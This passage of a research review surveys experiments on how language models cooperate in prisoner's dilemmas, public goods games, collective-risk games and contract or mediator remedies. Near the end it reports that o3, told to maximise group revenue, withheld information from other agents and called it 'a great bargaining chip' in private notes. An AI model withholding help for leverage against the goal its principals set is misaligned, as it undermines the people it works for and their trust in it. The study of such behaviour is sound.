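| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.2 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
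| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |

Most models defected when they saw no history, which makes sense because they could not tell whether anyone had cooperated. A short history raised cooperation sharply, but a longer one lowered it in five of the seven models. Cooperation fell furthest in the two GPT-OSS models, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models. But GPT-OSS 120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at all history lengths from 1 to 80, so its decline also depends on the game.

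Across the four games, Liu and colleagues count 18 of 28 model-game combinations as affected by the memory curse. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above. Some of the 18 changes were small. For example, Mistral's cooperation in the trust game fell from 38 per cent with 2 rounds of history to 35 per cent with 80.

A likely reason for the decline is that defections stay visible for longer. Players who see only two rounds of history lose sight of a single defection after two rounds, while players who see 80 can retaliate long afterwards, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record. To separate this effect from the difficulty of reading a long prompt, the researchers kept 80 rounds of history in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented mutual cooperation. This restored much of the cooperation in all five models they tested, so the content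 of the history matters and its length alone does not explain the decline.

When the researchers paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two, the agent with the longer history usually cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout in the trust game. But longer histories do not always reduce cooperation. In Fontana and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a constant defector when it saw the full history.

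Liu and colleagues also compared models that wrote out their reasoning with the same models answering directly. Cooperation usually declined less when the models answered directly. At 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 cooperated every time in one game when it answered directly, but only 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. This must have been the trust game, because Llama cooperated fully in the other three games even with reasoning. The researchers selected the game with the largest effect for each model, so the 93-point difference is an extreme result.

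In a further test, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on future-focused reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation at 80 rounds of history then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across all four games, to at least 95 per cent in each. The researchers selected the training examples by their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught Mistral to cooperate in general as well as to think about the future. Reasoning about future rounds can evidently support cooperation. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training amplifies the memory curse.

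### Public goods that need a minimum contribution

In the games so far, each contribution produces some benefit whatever the others do, but some public goods produce nothing until enough people contribute. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) defines such a game, in which each of n players receives a benefit k if at least m of them contribute, and every player who does not contribute keeps one unit.

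Suppose there are five players, three must contribute, and the benefit is 2. With exactly three contributors, the group earns 5 × 2 + 2 = 12 units. If all five contribute, it earns only 10, because two of them give up a unit without increasing the benefit. With two contributors it earns 3, less than the 5 units it would have if nobody contributed.

Free-riding is not a dominant strategy in this game, because the best choice depends on how many others a player expects to contribute. If exactly two others contribute, the player earns 2 by contributing and 1 by refusing. If more or fewer others contribute, refusing pays more. The game therefore has equilibria with no contributors and with exactly three, and a self-interested player who reasons well may contribute.

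*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, another 2026 study, uses a version of the public goods game in which a group must contribute for some time before it receives any return. It compares Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers describe as having high reasoning capability, with Llama3-8B, which they describe as more intuitive. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups contributed enough to reach the profitable stage.

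The researchers conclude that highly rational agents can fail at this kind of cooperation. But both models are small chat models, not reasoning models, and they come from different companies, so many things besides reasoning ability could explain the difference. If enough contributions would have made the project profitable for each member, Qwen may have free-ridden because it failed to plan ahead or trust the others, not because it was too rational.

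The study's results on communication fit this explanation. Cooperation rose substantially and became more stable when agents exchanged specific numerical commitments, while vague slogans helped only a little. Agents can use the numbers to judge whether the group is likely to reach the threshold, and later to check whether each agent kept its word. Outside incentives could be ineffective early on, when resources were scarce, and mixed populations were more likely to escape the deadlock. Contracts and mediators do more than such promises because they can make one player's cooperation depend on the others'.

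## Differences between developers and model generations

Most of the experiments described so far tested too few models to compare developers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, which produced 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Affonso labeled the options with neutral pairs of letters, such as J and F, and randomized their order, which Li and Shirado had not done. Affonso also told each model how many rounds it would play, ten in most games.

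Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar worth visiting only when fewer than 60 per cent of players go. The bar game has no dominant action, so it is not a social dilemma in the usual sense, but Affonso averages all ten games into one cooperation rate.

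### How much cooperation varied

Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played one another, themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat, with five trials planned per combination. Nine larger models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per combination.

| Models | Opponents | Cooperation, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, small | Models and scripts | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8 |
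| Anthropic, larger | Scripts only | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI, small | Models and scripts | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger | Scripts only | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Models and scripts | Gemini 2.0: 8.3; Gemini 2.5: 28.5; Gemini 3: 56.8 |
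| Google, Pro | Scripts only | Gemini 3: 56.2; Gemini 3.1: 35.7 |
| Other developers | Models and scripts | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

In successive generations, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's Flash models. Model size alone does not explain OpenAI's decline, because the rate fell within each size, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent among the Mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent among the Nano models. Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

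Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, generation or reasoning capability, but supports this with averages for each developer rather than a calculation of variance. In the 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between models, and Affonso's label of thinking or non-thinking accounts for about 1 per cent. That label is doubtful, because Affonso lists the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models as non-thinking, while de Melo and colleagues class GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 as reasoning models. Relabelling all the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models as thinking raises the label's share only to about 7 per cent, so the developer still matters more. However, the 40 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because sorting the same models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average.

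The choice of opponents also explains part of Anthropic's lead. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both cooperate mainly with partners who have just cooperated, but Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds and Haiku 4.5's in only 50 per cent. After a partner cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and Haiku 4.5 68.5 per cent. After a partner defected, the rates were 4.5 and 5.1 per cent. These figures imply that if both models' partners had cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of rounds and Haiku 4.5 in about 37 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment may be too large, since some scripted opponents cooperated only because Opus 4.6 did. Even so, the results are only weak evidence for Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative.

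The decline among OpenAI's small models remains under the same check. After a partner cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so only 10.5 per cent of the time.

### Thinking on and off

Three of Affonso's pairs compare a model that reasons before answering with a counterpart that does not. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played with reasoning on and off. The third pair, DeepSeek V3 and R1, consists of two models with different weights. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard deviations and assume that trials are independent.

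| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation without thinking, % | 39.8 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Cooperation with thinking, % | 39.3 | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | −0.5 (−5.2 to 4.2) | −2.0 (−5.5 to 1.5) | +5.6 (1.0 to 10.2) |
| After partner cooperated, without and with | 68.5, 67.9 | 54.0, 50.1 | 54.8, 50.7 |
| After partner defected, without and with | 5.1, 3.7 | 11.1, 6.6 | 8.8, 22.8 |

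Thinking made little or no difference to the average cooperation of Claude and Gemini. The intervals exclude a drop close to the one reported in 2025 for Qwen3-30B, which went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating.

The DeepSeek result reverses the 2025 one, in which R1 never cooperated in either dilemma and V3 sometimes did. The reversal comes from how the models responded to defection. In the table, R1 was slightly less likely than V3 to return a partner's cooperation but more than twice as likely to cooperate after a defection. A one-shot game has no earlier defection to respond to, so the two results do not contradict each other. R1 may have been more forgiving, or it may have paid less attention to what its partner had done. DeepSeek also updated both models during 2025, and Affonso does not say which releases were tested.

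Turning thinking on may have made little difference because the models also reasoned in their visible answers. Affonso collected about 546,000 written explanations of at least 30 characters, from all 25 models, so a model with thinking off could still work through the payoffs before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated much less when it had to write out its steps, so comparing visible with hidden reasoning may leave out most of the effect of deliberation.

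De Melo and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash at minimum thinking effort, but only in their harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant action. They ran one 20-round game in each of 18 conditions. The models still cooperated in every round except one, in which Claude defected to put pressure on a partner who kept defecting. The researchers take this as a sign that training, not only deliberation at the time of the choice, helps these models find the better action. They did not repeat the prisoner's dilemma at low effort.

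### Conflicting results for Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in a 2025 experiment, but in only 8.3 per cent of rounds in Affonso's experiment. A third experiment, by de Melo and colleagues, produced a result closer to the first.

| | Li and Shirado | Affonso | de Melo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | 1, future uncertain | 10, announced | 20 |
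| Options | Give or keep points | Neutral letters | Invest in project green or blue |
| Position of cooperative option | First | Random | First |
| Payoff if both cooperate | 200 | 3 | 5 |
| Payoff if both defect | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Payoffs if one defects (defector, cooperator) | 300, 0 | 5, 0 in the standard version | 7, 2 |
| Cooperation by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 8.3% over ten games | 73% in last rounds with generous partners |

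Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of first rounds, before any opponent had moved, so the opponents' play cannot explain the low figure. The mix of games cannot fully explain it either. Four of the ten games are prisoner's dilemmas. If all ten had equal weight, then even with no cooperation in the other six, the model would have cooperated in only 32 per cent of first rounds in the dilemma.

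Option order probably explains some of the difference, since the cooperative option came first in both experiments with high cooperation rates but in only half of Affonso's trials. However, a model that cooperated 96 per cent of the time when that option came first, and never when it came second, would still have averaged 48 per cent in Affonso's trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated less than that, so something else in Affonso's set-up must have pushed it towards defection.

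The announced length is one possible explanation, because it allows backward induction. The players in the 20-round experiment also seem to have known its length, since one of Gemini 3's explanations mentions the 19 rounds remaining. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash usually cooperated to the end with generous partners. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a game that used the payoffs from Affonso's standard version and showed players the current round but not the total. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15. The players could also exchange messages, so hiding the length may not explain the high cooperation.

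The payoffs may have contributed. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff by two thirds in Affonso's standard version, by half in Li and Shirado's game and by two fifths in the 20-round game. Affonso's harsh version pays a lone defector 7 and the cooperator 0, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would earn by always cooperating. Less than full cooperation in that version is therefore not necessarily worse for the pair.

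The wording is a more likely explanation for a gap this large. The other two prompts described giving or investing, whereas Affonso's used only letters and payoffs. It followed the format of Akata and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4 seldom reached joint cooperation. Such a prompt resembles a textbook exercise, where the standard answer is to defect. Written reasoning could have strengthened this effect, since de Melo and colleagues did not ask Gemini 2.0 Flash for explanations in their main runs.

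To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to run one release of the model on Li and Shirado's prompt, then change the labels, order and number of rounds one at a time. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal, but did not do so at scale.

### Last-round behaviour

Because nothing follows the last announced round, cooperation there is a way to distinguish a lasting disposition from a strategic one. Affonso reports the following rates, as percentages, over all the cooperation games:

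| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round nine. In round ten, Gemini defected in all 61 of its games, while Claude cooperated in 41 of 72 (57 per cent). Each combination was run only once, so Claude's true rate could be from about 45 to 68 per cent, which is still far above Gemini's. The 57 per cent also understates how often Claude cooperates with cooperative partners, because it includes games against scripts that defected.

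Reasoning training does not explain which models defect in the last round. Cooperation by GPT-4.1, a chat model, fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent in that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by almost half, while its successor's did not change.

In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the partners were scripts that either cooperated generously or exploited the player. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and facial expression. With generous partners, the shares cooperating in round 20 were:

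| Player | Cooperated in last round, % |
| --- | --- |
| People | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61 |

The three newer models cooperated at similar rates over the whole game, between 52 and 57 per cent, but they treated their partners very differently at the end. GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 last rounds, even when it had rated its partner as very likely to cooperate, so it was taking the extra points rather than protecting itself against an expected defection.

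Gemini 3 Flash was less predictable, cooperating in 26 of 30 last rounds with partners who had a good reputation but in only 9 of 30 with partners who had a bad one. Affonso describes the Gemini 3 family as always defecting in the last round, but that evidently does not hold for every Gemini 3 model in every setting. Affonso also cites last-round cooperation of 10 to 20 per cent among people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, far below the 52 per cent for people here.

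Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these games. Some smaller models do seem not to apply it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play a repeated public goods game. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt told them it was the last. Teo concludes that they respond to the general type of game without working out what their position in it implies.

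That explanation is less convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which handled the payoffs of the harmony game almost perfectly. But a stable value should also resist irrelevant changes to the prompt, and there is some evidence that a smaller Claude model's cooperation does not. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that random sequences inserted as messages raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation in the last round, and tended to raise it more than meaningful messages did.

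### Newer models in a collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a game originally designed to study climate change. The study does not compare thinking settings, but it does show what we can and cannot infer about a model's motives from its contributions.

Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose their remaining money with probability p. A player who contributes an equal share, 20 units, keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, contributing helps nobody.

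In groups made up of copies of one model, the results were:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Average contribution at 10% and 90% risk | Groups reaching the target, all risk levels, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 19.9 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100 |

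Four of the five models contributed about as much at zero risk as at other levels, even though the money disappeared, so concern for the other players cannot explain their contributions. The models seem to have paid their share out of habit, or more than their share in Grok's case. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk.

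GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, contributing nothing when there was no risk and about an equal share whenever there was any. So although GPT-5 Mini and Nano defected almost every time in Affonso's games, later OpenAI models do not always do the same in other games.

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, whether they would earn more on average by contributing and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. A model can evidently identify the more profitable choice and still not make it, so Claude's last-round cooperation in other games does not prove that it failed to see the gain from defecting.

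Last-round defection can lower a player's own expected payoff, so it is not always strategic. A version of Qwen3-235B without a thinking mode usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost never reached the target. When missing the target carries a 90 per cent risk of losing all remaining units, a player with 22 units left who pays the final 2 keeps 20 if the others also pay. A player who refuses, and so causes the group to miss the target, keeps 2.2 on average.

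Qwen3 did the same when it played with five scripted partners who contributed 2 in every round, and the group missed the target in almost every game. It was as likely to stop contributing when the group needed its contribution as when the group did not. Its choice depended on the round number rather than its potential payoff.

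## How goals, future play and enforceable agreements change the result

A model may defect in a one-shot dilemma because it cares only about its own points, or because the prompt tells it to earn as many points as it can. Under that instruction, defecting is the correct answer, and a model that cares a great deal about others could also choose it. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the goal in the prompt, or by changing the game so that cooperating raises the model's own score or at least doesn't lower it.

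### Defection under an instruction to maximise points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) tested six models in four one-shot games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash, entered once with reasoning and once without. Every combination of models played three times.

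Five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time overall but contributed only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Gemini defected with reasoning on and off, and so did Qwen3, which is not a reasoning model, so the researchers conclude that defection is no longer limited to reasoning models.

However, the researchers instructed every model, "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game". A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is then either disobeying the instruction or miscalculating. The researchers chose this goal on purpose, since standard game theory assumes that the payoffs include everything a player cares about. Their one-shot results therefore show that models can find the self-interested action when asked to, but are weak evidence about what the models would do without a stated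 goal.

Results for Qwen3 suggest that the prompt may matter a lot. With thinking off, Qwen3-30B cooperated in all 100 of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, in which the prompt set no goal. A later version of the same size, which has no thinking mode, almost always defected in *CoopEval*. The instruction in *CoopEval* could explain the change, but so could other differences. The later version had to write out its reasoning, and its options had the neutral labels A0 and A1 instead of "give" and "keep". Gemini with reasoning off was the only one of the six models that answered directly, so the evidence that models defect without deliberation comes from a single model. The prompts for the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game listed the cooperative action first, so a preference for the first option cannot explain the defections.

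### Instructions to be generous or selfish

If models defect mostly because of the goal they are given, a different goal should change their behavior. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish personas without changing the task description. The model played a one-shot dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma against several kinds of partner. It acted in line with its persona to some extent, and more clearly in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, there was some evidence that the cooperative personas returned a partner's cooperation.

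Phelps and Russell also review similar experiments, including one in which the economist John Horton had models choose between two ways of dividing money. He told them to care only about fairness, only about the two players' total payoff, or only about their own payoff. Newer versions of GPT-3 chose accordingly, while older versions made the same choices whatever he told them. So a model's choices can show something about a stated value only if the model is capable enough to act on it.

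The story used to present a game can imply a goal without stating one. In Lorè and Heydari's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated when the players were friends but always defected when they were chief executives, industry leaders negotiating over the environment, or colleagues competing for a promotion. The payoffs were the same in all four stories. GPT-3.5's choices also varied with the story, but less.

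These experiments used chat models, but newer models can also respond to a stated goal, as Claude and Gemini did in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game. But an instruction does not always remove the difference between models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' community-project prompt made o1-mini free-ride less, though the model still contributed much less than Llama.

If an experiment states a goal, that goal can therefore explain much of the defection. Otherwise the model has to assume a goal, and consistently assuming "maximise my own points" is itself a disposition. GPT-4o assumed this in the five-step argument that Li and Shirado published.

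### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* mainly tested whether models that pursue their own points will cooperate once it is in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues added four remedies to the games. The remedies work as follows in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

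In the repeated game, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. That is well above the 50 per cent chance needed to make cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner worthwhile.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in earlier rounds. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, which helps them distinguish a player who defected against a cooperator from one who was punishing a defector.

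A mediator is a program that chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this plan, delegating never earns a player less than defecting independently. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects for the player, as a self-interested player would have done anyway.

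A contract attaches payments between the players to their actions. Suppose that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. The payoffs, with the player's own first, become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now always earns 2 points and defecting always earns 1, so cooperation is the dominant action. If the payment is t, cooperating earns 2 against a cooperator and t against a defector, while defecting earns 3 − t and 1 respectively, so cooperation is dominant whenever t is above 1. The contract adds no points to the game, and nobody pays if both players cooperate. Signing is also safe, because the contract takes effect only if both players sign.

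The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. The models then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these remedies can support full cooperation between self-interested players. For the two that depend on future rounds, this holds if those rounds are likely enough. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse to sign any agreement, so whether a group cooperates depends on what its members expect of one another.

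### How well the remedies worked

The table below shows each model's average payoff across the four games and all its partners. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 when everyone cooperates.

| Model | No remedy | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediator | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1 | 62.4 | 37.5 | 27.3 | 86.3 | 55.7 |
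| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 8.5 | 62.7 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 86.8 | 105.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13.3 | 65.0 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 85.3 | 113.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3 | 58.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | −13.2 | 49.6 | 34.4 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9.0 | 53.5 | 39.9 | 31.5 | 58.3 | 77.8 |
| Average | 7.2 | 58.7 | 32.1 | 22.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 |

Every remedy raised the average, and contracts raised it most. Models that defected almost every time in the plain games cooperated readily when doing so increased their own payoff, much as newer models did in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game. The most common reasons they gave under the remedies were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

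Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's payoffs when games were repeated or had a mediator. With reasoning, Gemini earned slightly more under the two reputation systems and slightly less under contracts. The difference between GPT-4o and the newer models was larger. GPT-4o cooperated most in the plain games and earned least with mediators and contracts. It sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

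A model can score more than 100 by exploiting others or receiving payments from them, so an individual score doesn't measure how often it cooperates. Contracts can also leave one of the signatories worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Its results varied widely between the three repetitions, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

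Averages over all players are easier to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, each cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total payoff, and side payments cancel out. The average payoff therefore gives the overall cooperation rate:

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma, % | After selection, % | Public goods game, % | After selection, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
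| Repetition | 77 | 98 | 33 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | – | 17 | – |
| Fuller reputation | 36 | – | 10 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 100 | 47 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

Contracts worked far better than the other remedies in the three-player game. Repetition is harder to use there because withholding a contribution also hurts cooperators, as in Li and Shirado's groups. With a good contract, players don't need to judge their partners. In 94 per cent of cases, the models' contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. The models were worse at designing contracts for the trust game, where most models succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

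### Changing partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 77 per cent with a fixed partner to 41 per cent when partners changed, even though players could still see a new partner's record. Adding the records of earlier partners did not raise cooperation. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except Gemini defected in at least half of its first rounds with changing partners.

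Self-interest alone does not explain this pattern. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, which gives partners little reason to build a good reputation. They also cooperated less when the game was likely to last longer. In the version that showed only the partner's own record, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 54 per cent when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, but 32 per cent when that chance was 90 per cent. A player who calculated the value of a good reputation should have cooperated more when another round was more likely.

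The models seem to have handled direct retaliation well but reputation badly. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle to use long histories, which would fit what Liu, Li and colleagues found about longer histories in repeated games. But that difficulty would not explain why the models cooperated less when another round was more likely, because the prompt showed three rounds of history either way.

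### Selection for high earners

The columns headed "after selection" show what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. They started with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, they multiplied each model's share by exp(0.1u), where u is the model's average payoff against the current mix, and then rescaled the shares to sum to one.

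Without a remedy, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o lost points to the models that defected against it, so its share shrank, and the remaining models had no cooperator left to exploit. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent. Under repetition, a defector does well while it can find partners that keep cooperating after it defects. Once such partners become rare, it mostly meets players that defect in return, and it earns less than those players earn from one another.

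A model's earnings can depend heavily on its partners. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 earned the second most when all six models were equally common, but the second least after selection. The simulation changes only how common each model is, not how it behaves, so it cannot show what would happen if developers trained a model to earn more in these games. The researchers did not run the simulation for reputation, because a model's payoff there depends on a population of changing partners.

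### When helping costs nothing

The remedies in *CoopEval* reward models for cooperating, so they cannot show whether a model would help others for their sake. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by telling models to work for the group and ensuring that helping left them no worse off.

Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds as employees of a fictional company. Each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other employees held. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks without limit. Sending information was free, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt included the sentence "Your goal is maximizing the system's overall revenue." Agents that always asked, shared and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks on average.

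To find out why a group fell short of this, the researchers also automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the program sends all the requests, agents mainly have to answer them. When the program answers every request, they only have to ask for information and submit their tasks. The results, as percentages of the 204 tasks, were:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
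| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent of the possible tasks under the normal rules but 95 per cent when the program answered its requests. It could evidently do the work, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that it failed under the normal rules because it withheld information. They conclude the same about o3-mini and GPT-5 mini.

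o3's private notes support this. About 39 per cent of them contained explicit talk of withholding or leverage, and in one o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such talk. Bargaining could make sense for a selfish agent, because refusing to share might persuade others to give something in return. But o3's instructions were to maximise the group's revenue, and for that purpose it made no sense. This is better evidence of a competitive disposition than defection in *CoopEval*, where the instructions called for it.

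The evidence is weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, and it answered about 95 per cent of requests under the normal rules. It also completed far fewer tasks when the program made its requests than when it made them itself, which withholding alone does not explain. In the automated condition, o3-mini submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, and o3 only 43 per cent. Some of the shortfall that the researchers attribute to a lack of cooperation was therefore a failure to submit tasks that were ready.

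Yadav and colleagues then tried two small changes. In one, they explicitly told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. In the other, they paid the sender 1,000 dollars for each piece shared, a tenth of the value of a task. Explicit instructions raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 63, and payment raised it to 100. Payment also raised the share of requests o3 answered from 60 to 69 per cent, but the instructions did not increase it. Instructions helped GPT-5 mini more than payment did, doubling its output. Its output may have been limited more by unclear instructions on how to work for the group than by a lack of incentive.

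Reasoning training does not explain the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came closest to the maximum. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in Li and Shirado's dilemmas, reached 70 per cent when the program sent the requests. The researchers found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its output (r = 0.16). But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study cannot settle the question in its title.

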